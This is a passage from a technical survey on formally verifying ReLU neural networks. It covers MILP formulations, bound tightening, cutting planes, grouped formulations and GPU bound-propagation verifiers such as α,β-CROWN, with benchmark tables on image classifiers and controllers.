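The number of unstable neurons is still an imperfect predictor of verification time. The residual network has by far the most, at 1,906, but is much faster to verify than the network with 298. The residual network was trained to minimise a bound derived from a linear relaxation, which probably made the relaxation tight enough to settle most images directly. For at least 90 per cent of images, the solver explored no more than one subproblem.

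This ease came with low accuracy, as the residual network misclassifies 73 per cent of the unaltered test photographs. A verifier that handles 107,496 ReLUs in such a network may fail on a far smaller one with ordinary accuracy. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using α,β-CROWN, a specialised verifier that combines linear bound propagation with its own branch and bound. On a residual network of the same size, trained the same way, the verifier decided every image in about two seconds. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons and 99 per cent accuracy, it left half the images undecided even with 2,000 seconds for each.

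For the small convolutional network with the LP-based training, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each of the 10,000 test images was misclassified, either already or after some change of at most 0.1 per pixel. The total was 4.38 per cent, the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier at this size of change. A strong gradient attack had found errors for 4.11 per cent of images, missing 27 vulnerable ones, and the best earlier proof gave an upper bound of 5.82 per cent. The attack missed far more on a network trained and tested with larger changes, of up to 0.4, where it found errors for 39.22 per cent of images and the exact figure was 48.98 per cent.

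### When tighter bounds repay the time

Tightening bounds is worthwhile only if it saves more time in the search than it takes. In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 networks on MNIST and computed bounds with both LPs and MILPs. The LP bounds were usually close to the MILP bounds and took much less time to compute. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound.

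They then solved verification problems with these bounds and with a third, cruder kind, looser than interval arithmetic, that uses one limit for a whole layer. Each problem had a time limit of one hour, excluding the time spent computing bounds. The most problems were solved to optimality with MILP bounds. But LP bounds did better overall at bringing the optimality gap below 1 per cent, and on shallow networks even the crude bounds did as well as the others. With only ten problems per architecture, small differences may be due to chance.

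Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb. They also suggest a hybrid that uses crude bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, where LP bounds are weakest. But each MILP also takes longest in those layers.

Plate and colleagues found a similar benefit from LP bounds on their 1,080 networks. Compared with interval arithmetic, the LPs roughly halved the width of the bounds and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points. Solver time fell by 43 per cent on problems that Gurobi could solve with either set of bounds, but the number of problems it could solve hardly rose. They did not try MILP bounds because they judged that the effort of computing them would soon outweigh the savings.

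That judgement depends on how one organises the MILPs. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) limits each MILP to a window of a few layers. With a window of two, the MILP for a neuron in the third layer starts from the outputs of the first layer and lets each vary freely within its known bounds. The window then moves forward one layer. This method loses some information about how the early neurons depend on one another, but it stops the MILPs from growing with depth. The solver stops work on each MILP after 30 seconds, or as soon as it proves that the neuron is stable.

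They tested the method on 85 MNIST problems from the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The networks have 256 neurons in each hidden layer and about 756 in total on average. Each problem had a total time limit of 20 minutes, and times are averages in seconds.

| Bounds | Unstable neurons | Computing bounds | Final MILP | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 3.5 | 709 | 37 |
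| CROWN | 302 | 3.5 | 346 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 4.9 | 341 | 61 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 102 | 121 | 81 | 79 |
| MILPs over a window | 102 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

Both kinds of MILP bounds left about a third as many unstable neurons as CROWN. Compared with CROWN, the windowed MILPs cut the total time by more than half, and the MILPs over all earlier layers cut it by about 42 per cent. The linear relaxation of the final program also became much tighter. With interval bounds, it fell short of proving the property by about 25,000 on average, compared with 578 with α-CROWN and 0.64 with MILPs over all earlier layers. The windowed method took less than five minutes to solve one problem that none of the competition's complete verifiers had solved.

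The window must be long enough. On the same problem, a two-layer window stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth hidden layers, while a three-layer window stabilised almost as many as the full programs did.

The times also depend on hardware that few modellers have. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads, so 90 seconds of bounding can amount to nearly 13 hours of work on one thread. On an ordinary machine, the fast methods could easily be the better choice. Even with all those threads, the fast methods solved more problems when the time budget was short, because the MILPs for the bounds were still running.

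### Reusing the bounds

Bounds that take a long time to compute are easier to justify if several optimisation problems share them. Sosnin and Tsay studied neural networks that control a physical system, such as a vehicle, by choosing an action at every time step. To check safety, they bounded the states that the system could reach after four steps. The program contains a copy of the network for each step, so a six-layer controller becomes a 24-layer network.

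A good controller steers the system back towards its target, so the true range of states shrinks over time. Only the MILP bounds shrank with it, while the others grew exponentially, although the tighter ones grew more slowly.

The table covers 100 controllers, each with six layers of ten neurons. The relaxation gap compares the optimum of the linear relaxation with the true optimum. Times are in seconds, and the solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved within an hour.

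| Bounds | Relaxation gap | Computing bounds | Solving | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 | 933 | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| LPs | 5,016% | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| LPs with a stronger formulation | 3,134% | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| MILPs, one layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.7 | 809 | 76 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 40% | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

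For a single problem, full MILP bounds take too long. The average total time is 1,132 seconds with them, compared with 433 with ordinary LPs and 357 with LPs that use a stronger formulation. But each solution gives only one flat boundary of the reachable set, and an engineer usually wants several in different directions. The same activation bounds can be reused for all of them, so at these average times MILP bounds take less total time than ordinary LPs from the third boundary and less than the stronger LPs from the fourth. The averages understate this advantage because they exclude problems that could not be solved with the weaker bounds.

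Tightening the bounds helped much less in another test, which looked for the largest difference between a network and the conventional controller it imitates. Exact bounds reduced average solving time only from 1,238 to 885 seconds. Most of the difficulty came from the conventional controller's own binary variables, which the network's bounds could not remove.

### Using binary variables only where they matter

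A compromise between LPs and full MILPs is to keep a few important binary variables and relax the rest. Every such partial MILP gives a valid bound, and the solver can finish it quickly if it has few binary variables, but choosing which ones to keep is difficult.

To tighten a neuron's bound, Liao and colleagues first solve one LP and use its solution to estimate how much the bound would improve if any one earlier ReLU were exact instead of relaxed. The estimate is never below the true improvement, so a ReLU with a low estimate can safely stay relaxed. An earlier rule, which chose neurons by their outgoing weights, needed about six times as many binary variables for equally tight bounds.

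Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for a short time to settle the easy images, then applies partial MILPs to the rest. On six networks that are hard to verify, the largest with 16,634 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN alone left 20 to 58 per cent of images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The combination left 8 to 15 per cent undecided and averaged 46 to about 420 seconds per image. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, a full MILP with every ReLU exact proved only 40 per cent of images robust, even with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

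*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) follows a similar principle. It computes computationally intensive bounds, which involve several neurons at once, for only a few selected neurons.

Bounds can also tighten during the search, because every branch narrows the set of possible inputs. Recomputing all of them for each subproblem would take too long, since hidden neurons usually far outnumber outputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a faster update that runs on graphics processors.

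### Where tightening fails

No procedure can stabilise a neuron that switches on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Large input domains contain many such neurons, and even exact bounds leave their binary variables in place. Tjeng and colleagues trained one network to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1, and the number of neurons they could not prove stable jumped once they allowed changes above 0.102. Constraint learning usually involves much larger input domains than this.

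An optimisation problem may also need many copies of the network. In *DCEmbed*, Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026) tested a problem that allocates limited treatments among 800 water samples, using a 128-neuron classifier to predict whether each sample becomes drinkable. The 800 copies contain 102,400 neurons. Tightening the bounds removed only 13 per cent of the binary variables, leaving about 89,160. Averaged over the run, the solver's distance from the best known solution was 97 per cent of its starting distance. Tightening is also slow at this scale. If each LP took a tenth of a second, solving two for every neuron would take almost six hours on one thread.

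A second problem had 4,913 copies of a single layer of 64 neurons. Tightening removed 46 per cent of the binary variables, but 170,714 remained, and the solver was still 4.81 per cent from the optimum after three minutes. Gurobi's own tool for embedding networks found the optimum in about a minute and a half, so tightening the bounds did not produce the faster program.

Every method works less well as networks get deeper. LPs slow the exponential growth of the constants but don't stop it. In one of Plate and colleagues' networks with ten hidden layers, they still made the last layer's constants about 100 times smaller. MILPs can avoid the growth, but the MILP for a neuron near the output contains almost the whole network and may be nearly as hard to solve as the original problem. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, published in September 2026, still describes general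 solvers as limited to fairly small networks with no more than a few hidden layers. Modellers who control the training can also penalise large constants from the start, which is the subject of *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026).

A neuron's big-M relaxation can still be loose when its activation bounds are exact, as it is for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square. The big-M constants are already as tight as possible, so removing the remaining error requires different constraints.

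## Stronger formulations and cutting planes

Because the big-M constraints depend on a neuron's inputs only through their weighted sum, the relaxation of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) allows an output of 0.25 at (1, 0), where the true output is 0. Stronger formulations constrain the inputs individually, which can remove all the error within a neuron. They also make the program larger, so they help only if the tighter bounds save more time than the extra size adds.

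### Copying the inputs

The classical remedy goes back to Egon Balas's work on choices between sets of constraints. It splits the input x into two parts, a for the active state and v for the inactive state. If each input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, the constraints are:

- xᵢ = aᵢ + vᵢ for every input
- Lᵢz ≤ aᵢ ≤ Uᵢz
- Lᵢ(1 − z) ≤ vᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(1 − z)
- y = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + bz, and y ≥ 0
- w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + b(1 − z) ≤ 0

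If z = 1, then v is zero, a equals x, and y equals the pre-activation, which must be at least 0. If z = 0, then a is zero, y is 0, and the pre-activation must be at most 0. If z is fractional, then a/z is an input in the active state, v/(1 − z) is an input in the inactive state, and x is a weighted average of the two. The relaxation is therefore the convex hull of the neuron's graph.

At the input (1, 0), a₁ can be at most z and v₁ at most 1 − z. They must add up to 1, so a₁ = z. The second input is 0, so a₂ = 0. The output is then z − 1.5z = −0.5z, which is nonnegative only if z = 0, so the false output of 0.25 is no longer possible.

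This extended formulation is ideal, meaning that z is 0 or 1 at every corner point of its linear relaxation. But it needs a separate copy of each neuron's inputs. In the classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons each, that makes 642,000 copies, one for each weight into a hidden neuron. (Only a needs variables of its own, because v = x − a.) With the inputs and the neurons' outputs, there are 643,784 continuous variables, compared with 1,784 in the big-M formulation. Both formulations have the same binary variables.

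Such formulations are large, and Anderson and colleagues mention a folklore observation that they also perform worse than expected in solvers based on the simplex method. The likely cause is degeneracy, where many different bases describe the same vertex, so the method can make many pivots without leaving that vertex. For example, when z = 0, the constraints bound every aᵢ above and below by 0.

### One inequality for each subset of inputs

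Anderson and colleagues found a formulation that is just as tight but needs no copies. Let tᵢ = wᵢxᵢ be the contribution of input i to the weighted sum, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the smallest and largest values it can take over the input's range. In the extended formulation, y is bz plus the sum of the terms wᵢaᵢ, and each term has two upper limits:

- wᵢaᵢ ≤ qᵢz, because aᵢ lies within z times the input's range
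- wᵢaᵢ ≤ tᵢ − pᵢ(1 − z), because wᵢaᵢ = tᵢ − wᵢvᵢ, and wᵢvᵢ is at least pᵢ(1 − z)

Neither limit contains a copy. Choosing one of them for every input and adding them up gives an upper limit on y. If I is the set of inputs for which we choose tᵢ − pᵢ(1 − z), the result is

y ≤ bz + (sum of tᵢ − pᵢ(1 − z) over inputs in I) + (sum of qᵢz over all other inputs)

Each subset I gives one such inequality. Together with y ≥ g, y ≥ 0 and the input ranges, these inequalities form an ideal formulation whose only extra variable is z.

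For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square, each contribution runs from 0 to 1, and the four subsets give:

| Subset I | Inequality | Limit on y at (1, 0) with z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | y ≤ 0.5z | 0.25 |
| {1, 2} | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z | 0.25 |
| {1} | y ≤ x₁ − 0.5z | 0.75 |
| {2} | y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z | −0.25 |

The empty subset and the full subset give the two big-M constraints. The inequality for the subset {2} cuts off the false solution, which has y = 0.25.

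The inputs of a neuron with 784 inputs have 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets, or about 10²³⁶. If the neuron is unstable and none of its weights is zero, leaving out any one of these inequalities would loosen the relaxation. No solver could store them all, but it needs only a few. It can start with the big-M constraints, solve the relaxation, add inequalities that the relaxed solution violates, and solve again. An added inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut, and finding one is called separation.

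Separation is fast here because the choice for one input does not affect the choice for any other. To find the smallest upper limit on y, take the smaller of the two limits for each input. In other words, put input i in I exactly when

tᵢ < pᵢ(1 − z) + qᵢz

If the relaxed y exceeds the resulting limit, this inequality is the most violated in the family; otherwise, the solution violates none of them. A neuron with 784 inputs needs only 784 comparisons.

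At the false solution above, the right-hand side of the rule is 0.5 for both inputs. The first input contributes 1 and is left out of I, while the second contributes 0 and is included, so I = {2}.

That single cut solves the earlier profit example, which maximises y − 0.4x₂. Adding y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z to y ≤ 0.5z gives 2y ≤ x₂, so the profit is at most 0.1x₂, which is at most 0.1. The dual bound falls from 0.25 to the true maximum of 0.1, and the solver can stop without branching.

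One cut also corrects the bound for the network that computes the maximum of two numbers as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation allowed this network to output 1.5 on the unit square. For the subset {2}, the contribution −x₂ ranges from −1 to 0, and the inequality becomes y ≤ −x₂ + (1 − z) + z = 1 − x₂. The network's output, x₂ + y, is therefore at most 1, which is its true maximum.

Anderson and colleagues derive similar families for other cases. The leaky ReLU and the ReLU whose inputs encode categories, such as which of the four bases occupies each position in a DNA sequence, both have ideal formulations with equally fast separation. For max pooling over more than two numbers, their formulation gives the convex hull of the true input-output pairs, both initially and after every branching step, but it is not always ideal.

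### How much the cuts save

Anderson and colleagues tested the cuts on a convolutional classifier of MNIST digits with 692 ReLUs. Each of the 100 problems was to find how far a given wrong label's score could exceed the right label's when every pixel of a test image could change by up to 0.1. They trained the network once normally and once with an ℓ₁ penalty, which raised the share of stable neurons from 28 to 73 per cent. They ran Gurobi 7.5.2 on a single thread for up to 30 minutes per problem. The table shows geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values.

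| Formulation | Ordinary: seconds | Ordinary: remaining gap | ℓ₁ penalty: seconds | ℓ₁ penalty: remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | 1,800 | 125.6% | 1,646 | 21.5% |
| Big-M, Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 6.0% | 435 | 1.8% |
| Extended | 890 | 1.3% | 1,120 | 3.0% |
| Big-M, subset cuts | 174 | 0.5% | 9 | 0% |

On the ordinary network, solving with the subset cuts was seven times as fast as with Gurobi's general-purpose cuts. This understates the difference, because 79 of the 100 problems were unfinished at the time limit with Gurobi's cuts, and each of these counts as only 1,800 seconds. Without any cuts, Gurobi finished none. The extended formulation left 19 unfinished, so for a network of this size it is more reliable than big-M, even though it is a larger formulation.

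The penalty helped the subset cuts most. They solved every problem on the regularised network in under two minutes and were about 47 times as fast as Gurobi's cuts. The extended formulation gained nothing from the regularised network.

A larger network gives a less favourable picture. It has about 3,600 ReLUs, and each pixel could change by up to 10/256. Anderson and colleagues did not try to solve these problems to optimality. They compared only the dual bounds that Gurobi reached before its first branching step:

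| Formulation | Dual bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cuts | 302 | 3 |
| Big-M, subset cuts | 255 | 8 |
| Big-M, Gurobi's own cuts | 247 | 613 |
| Big-M, Gurobi's own cuts, stopped after 15 seconds | 290 | 15 |
| Extended | None | 1,800 |

The subset cuts achieved most of the improvement in about 1/75 of the time that Gurobi's own cuts needed. This took only a few rounds, because Gurobi stopped calling the separation routine long before the violated inequalities ran out. For the extended formulation, Gurobi could not solve even the first linear program within 30 minutes.

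But a proof of robustness requires a negative bound, and 255 is far above zero. The cuts improved the bound by 15 per cent, so almost all of the reduction needed must come from branching or tighter activation bounds.

### Passing the relaxation barrier

The convex relaxation barrier that Salman and colleagues measured applies to verifiers that relax each ReLU as a function of its pre-activation alone. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) overcame it in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* while still relaxing one neuron at a time. They relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together, as the subset inequalities do, but omit the binary variable z so that fast verifiers without binary variables can use the result.

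Their inequalities describe the convex hull of a neuron's input-output pairs when each input has its own range. To find the tightest one at a given input, compute how far each contribution lies along its range:

rᵢ = (tᵢ − pᵢ)/(qᵢ − pᵢ)

This is 0 at the smallest contribution and 1 at the largest. Then:

1. Start with every contribution at its largest value, which makes the pre-activation as high as possible.
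2. Go through the inputs in increasing order of rᵢ and lower each contribution to its smallest value, for as long as the pre-activation stays at or above 0.
3. Let I be the set of inputs lowered so far, m the pre-activation reached, and h the next input, which would make the pre-activation negative.

The inequality is

y ≤ (sum of tᵢ − pᵢ over inputs in I) + m × rₕ

In the earlier example, a neuron adds up 100 inputs between −1 and 1, with half of them at 1 and half at −1. The true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows 50. The procedure starts with every input at 1, which gives a pre-activation of 100, and first lowers the fifty inputs whose actual value is −1. Each change subtracts 2, which brings the pre-activation to m = 0. The contributions of these fifty inputs are at their smallest values, so the sum over I is also 0 and the inequality gives y ≤ 0.

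For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), the family consists of y ≤ 0.5x₁ and y ≤ 0.5x₂. The top side of the triangle, y ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂), is the average of the two, so it becomes redundant. A MILP solver should still use the inequalities that contain z instead. If it adds only y ≤ 0.5x₁ and y ≤ 0.5x₂ to the big-M constraints, the output at (1, 0) is correct, but z can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and a fractional z may cause unnecessary branching. The cut y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z forces z to be 0 at (1, 0).

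Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on these inequalities. One, FastC2V, is a form of linear bound propagation that starts from the usual lines and improves some of them. It makes a backward pass to find the network input at which the bound is worst, then a forward pass to compute each neuron's value there from the lines. If a neuron's value violates any of the new inequalities, FastC2V replaces that neuron's upper line with the most violated inequality. It then recomputes the bound and keeps the better of the two.

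For each neuron it needs to bound, OptC2V solves a linear program with triangle relaxations, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron, and solves again, for three rounds.

They tested both on seven networks, using the first 1,000 test images and skipping any the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images proved robust on four of the networks, with the average time per image in brackets. DeepPoly is a propagation method that uses the same lines as CROWN, and kPoly relaxes several neurons jointly.

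| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | MNIST, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| LPs with triangles | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
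| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Upper limit set by attacks | 842 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

The row for LPs with triangles represents the barrier. FastC2V verified more images than these LPs on six of the seven networks, and on the network with nine layers of 200 neurons it was also about 50 times as fast. The exception was a larger convolutional network trained to be robust, where FastC2V verified 691 images and the LPs verified 743. OptC2V verified more images than the LPs on all seven networks and was competitive with kPoly, although it does not use the correlations between neurons that kPoly uses.

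On the network with six layers of 100 neurons, OptC2V proved 429 images robust, while attacks failed on 842, so much of the gap remains. No relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can be tighter than this one for the same input ranges, so closing the rest of the gap requires tighter ranges, joint relaxations or branching. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining their inequalities with joint relaxations, since the two remove different errors.

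### Grouping the inputs

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise between big-M, which treats all of a neuron's inputs as one sum, and the extended formulation, which copies each input. They divide the inputs into groups, add up the contributions within each group, and copy only the group sums. The result is equivalent to big-M with a single group and to the extended formulation with one group per input.

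Each neuron needs one extra variable per group. For the classifier with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, the number of continuous variables rises from 1,784 to 3,784 with two groups and to 5,784 with four.

A formulation with N groups includes exactly the subset inequalities whose subset I is a union of whole groups, so it has 2ᴺ of them. Two groups give the two big-M constraints and two further inequalities, while four groups give 16 inequalities. Dividing a group in two always tightens the relaxation.

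The choice of groups affects how tight the relaxation is. For example, consider the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2), with inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 1, 0, 0) the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows 1. If the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the subset {3, 4} gives y ≤ x₃ + x₄ + 2z − 2z = 0, which removes the error. If the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, both new inequalities give only y ≤ 1, so the error remains. At (1, 0, 1, 0), the second grouping removes the error and the first does not.

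No grouping is best at every input, so Tsay and colleagues try to treat the inputs evenly. They sort the weights and cut the sorted list into equal-sized groups, so that each group contains similar weights. In a group with weights 1 and 100, the second input would dominate the sum and the first would be almost unconstrained. In their experiments, this grouping beat random groups and groups that deliberately mixed large and small weights. Once they tightened the bounds with LPs, poorly chosen groups did worse than plain big-M.

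They compared the formulations on three tasks, with 100 images per network and a one-hour limit per problem in Gurobi 9.1. The first task is to maximise the score difference when the pixel changes add up to at most 5. The second is verification, and the third is to find the smallest total change that produces a chosen wrong label. For selected results, the table gives the number of problems solved, followed by the average time in seconds for problems that all three formulations solved.

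| Task and network | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference, MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 100 (58) | 100 (43) | 100 (84) |
| Score difference, MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 38 (1,587) | 59 (588) | 48 (1,085) |
| Score difference, CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 62 (1,982) | 69 (1,083) | 85 (753) |
| Verification, MNIST, convolutional, 0.075 per pixel | 30 (633) | 52 (140) | 42 (282) |
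| Verification, CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, 0.01 per pixel | 40 (744) | 72 (176) | 35 (1,041) |
| Smallest change, MNIST, 2 layers of 50 | 52 (675) | 93 (151) | 89 (167) |

Two groups beat big-M in every row. Four groups did even better on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, but solved fewer problems than big-M on the convolutional one. Tsay and colleagues explain that easy problems need few subproblems, so they benefit more from small linear programs than from tight ones. On harder problems, a tighter relaxation can save enough subproblems to justify its size. In their tests of the score difference, performance improved with more groups at first but declined from about seven, far fewer than one per input.

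The grouped formulations also did better than big-M with subset cuts under each of several schedules for how often the solver looked for cuts. They are more practical too, because a modeller can write them down in advance and pass them to any solver, whereas generating cuts during the search requires access to the solver's internal routines.

The same idea works beyond neural networks, because a ReLU is just one example of a choice between sets of constraints, with one set for each of its two states. *Partition-Based Formulations* builds on *Between steps* (2021), which introduced the grouping for such choices in general. *P-split formulations* (Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay, 2022) extended the method to any number of alternatives, each with several constraints, including nonlinear ones. Clustering involves this kind of choice, since each data point must belong to one of several clusters.

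Kronqvist and colleagues prove that using one group is again equivalent to big-M and that, for linear constraints, using one group per variable gives the convex hull of the alternatives. For nonlinear constraints, the grouped formulations are usually weaker than the hull, but they avoid the numerical problems that the exact hull formulation can cause. The general version needs more auxiliary variables than the ReLU version, where both alternatives involve the same weighted sum and can share their group sums.

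Adding groups is guaranteed not to loosen the relaxation only if the groups' bounds are independent, meaning that all the groups can reach their extreme values at once. The bounds are independent when each input has its own range, but bounds computed with LPs usually aren't, because the LPs account for how the inputs depend on one another. Tsay and colleagues found that every grouped formulation improved when they kept the LP bounds on the whole weighted sum alongside those on the groups.

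Kronqvist and colleagues tested 320 problems, including clustering problems and trained ReLU networks. On many of them, a grouped formulation needed about as many subproblems as the convex hull formulation but took roughly a tenth of the time. It also needed fewer subproblems and less time than big-M.

### Ideal neurons in a loose network

A network's relaxation can be loose even when the formulation of each neuron is ideal. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and let a second-layer neuron compute ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Since h₁ + h₂ = |x| ≤ 1, the output is always 0. But the ideal formulation of the last neuron lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently between 0 and 1. At x = 0, the first layer's relaxation allows h₁ = h₂ = 0.5, and the convex hull of the last neuron then allows an output of 0.25.

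No subset inequality can cut this point off, because it satisfies the tightest relaxation of each neuron separately. Solving an LP can remove the error by showing that h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1, which makes the last neuron stable. Cuts and activation bounds correct different errors, so a solver benefits from both. Tsay and colleagues found in experiments that tightening the bounds with LPs greatly improved every formulation, including those that were already tight for each neuron. This tightening takes six LPs per neuron with two groups, compared with two for big-M.

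Cuts also make the constraint matrix denser. A subset cut contains the individual inputs in I, so it repeats their weights. If a solver adds one cut for every neuron in the classifier with two hidden layers of 500, and each cut includes half of the neuron's inputs, the cuts add about 321,000 nonzero entries to a matrix that had roughly 650,000. A second round would add as many again, and the solver keeps the cuts in later linear programs. Botoeva and colleagues found it best for their verifier to look for cuts at fewer than 0.025 per cent of the subproblems.

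Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers and from versions of Gurobi that are now several years old. Fang and Serra, writing in October 2026, still present big-M as the standard encoding. They list tighter formulations among the advanced topics and note that these are often much larger but may need fewer subproblems. If a big-M program is too slow, a formulation with two groups per neuron is probably the easiest alternative to try, since it adds few variables and needs no separation routine.

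## Specialised verifiers that replace the general solver

Tighter activation bounds and cuts reduce the number of subproblems in branch and bound, but a MILP solver still has to solve a large, dense linear program (LP) at each one. The strongest complete verifiers keep the branching but get their dual bounds from linear bound propagation instead of LPs. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it runs well on a graphics processor (GPU), whereas LP solvers gain little from one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that bound propagation, even with the extra tuning described below, can be ten to a hundred times as fast as solving an LP.

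### A bound worked out by hand

An earlier example shows the whole method. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a wrong label's score minus the right label's score is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.6

The true maximum is −0.1, so no allowed input fools the network. To prove this, a verifier needs a dual bound below zero.

To bound the output from above, the verifier uses the top side of the triangle for a neuron with a positive weight and the lower line, with its adjustable slope α, for a neuron with a negative weight. Here it replaces ReLU(x) with (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(x − 0.5) with α(x − 0.5), which gives

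output ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5α − 0.1

The right-hand side is linear, so its maximum is at one end of the input range and equals |0.5 − α| + 0.5α − 0.1. With α = 0, as in CROWN, the bound is 0.4.

In a deeper network, one pass from the output back to the input takes roughly as much work as computing a gradient by backpropagation. The same procedure gives the activation bounds by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output.

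### Tuning the slopes

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use gradient descent to search for the best slope and stop at any point. The bound falls by 0.05 for each 0.1 increase in α, from 0.4 at α = 0 to 0.15 at α = 0.5, and then rises again.

This is α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced for use inside branch and bound. With fixed activation bounds, it can at best match the LP. But the slopes in early layers also affect the activation bounds of later layers, and gradient steps can improve the slopes and bounds together. An LP solver has to fix the activation bounds beforehand, because treating them as variables would make the program nonlinear. Xu and colleagues show a case in which α-CROWN soon gives a tighter bound than an LP built from the initial activation bounds, and a new LP built from the improved activation bounds is slightly tighter still.

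### Splitting a neuron without an LP

A bound of 0.15 settles nothing, so the verifier has to branch. Suppose it splits on the second neuron, ReLU(x − 0.5). In the subproblem where this neuron is active, the bound becomes

(x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5) − 0.6 = 0.4 − 0.5x

Over the full input range, the maximum is 0.9, at x = −1. This is worse than before the split, and the subproblem excludes that input, since the neuron is active only if x ≥ 0.5. An LP would include this condition as a constraint, but ordinary bound propagation does not use it.

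Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restore the condition with a multiplier. They add β(x − 0.5) to the bound, where β is at least 0. This term is never negative inside the subproblem, so the sum is still an upper bound there:

output ≤ (β − 0.5)x + 0.4 − 0.5β

Gradient steps raise β from 0 to 0.5, and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.15. The other subproblem, where x ≤ 0.5, works the same way with the term β(0.5 − x).

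| How the verifier handles the split | Second neuron active | Second neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the condition on x | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Uses the best multiplier | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Also updates the first neuron's activation bounds | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN always matches the LP when the activation bounds are fixed and the slopes and multipliers are optimal. The last row gives a tighter result because the split also narrows the range of the first neuron's pre-activation. Both bounds are now negative, which completes the verification.

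Splitting on the first neuron would have been quicker, because suitable slopes alone then give bounds of −0.1 and −0.6. Verifiers therefore use some computation to choose which neuron to split. The BaBSR rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound, while filtered smart branching computes the bounds for the most promising candidates. On one CIFAR-10 network, filtered smart branching cut β-CROWN's average number of subproblems from about 510,000 to 208,000.

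Multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible combinations of neuron states. If the first neuron is inactive and the second is active, x must be at most 0 and at least 0.5. Without multipliers, the bound for this subproblem is 0.9, and the verifier cannot tighten it because no unstable neuron remains to split. Xu and colleagues therefore fell back on an LP solver when too many subproblems had accumulated. In β-CROWN, the two conditions contribute the terms −β₁x and β₂(x − 0.5). Setting β₁ = β₂ − 1 gives a bound of −0.1 − 0.5β₂, which falls without limit as β₂ grows. The verifier can therefore discard the subproblem, and it no longer needs an LP solver to be complete.

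### What a cheaper bound buys

All these calculations have the same form for every subproblem, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once. Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 to 400. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a GPU can now handle tens of thousands at once when the verifier splits the range of the inputs instead of the neurons. Input splitting suits controllers with a handful of inputs but is infeasible for images, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

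A common test uses three CIFAR-10 classifiers, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties each. Each property is that no small change to a particular image makes the network score one particular wrong label above the correct one. The time limit was one hour per property. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the percentage of time-outs in brackets. Its last two rows come from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

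| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
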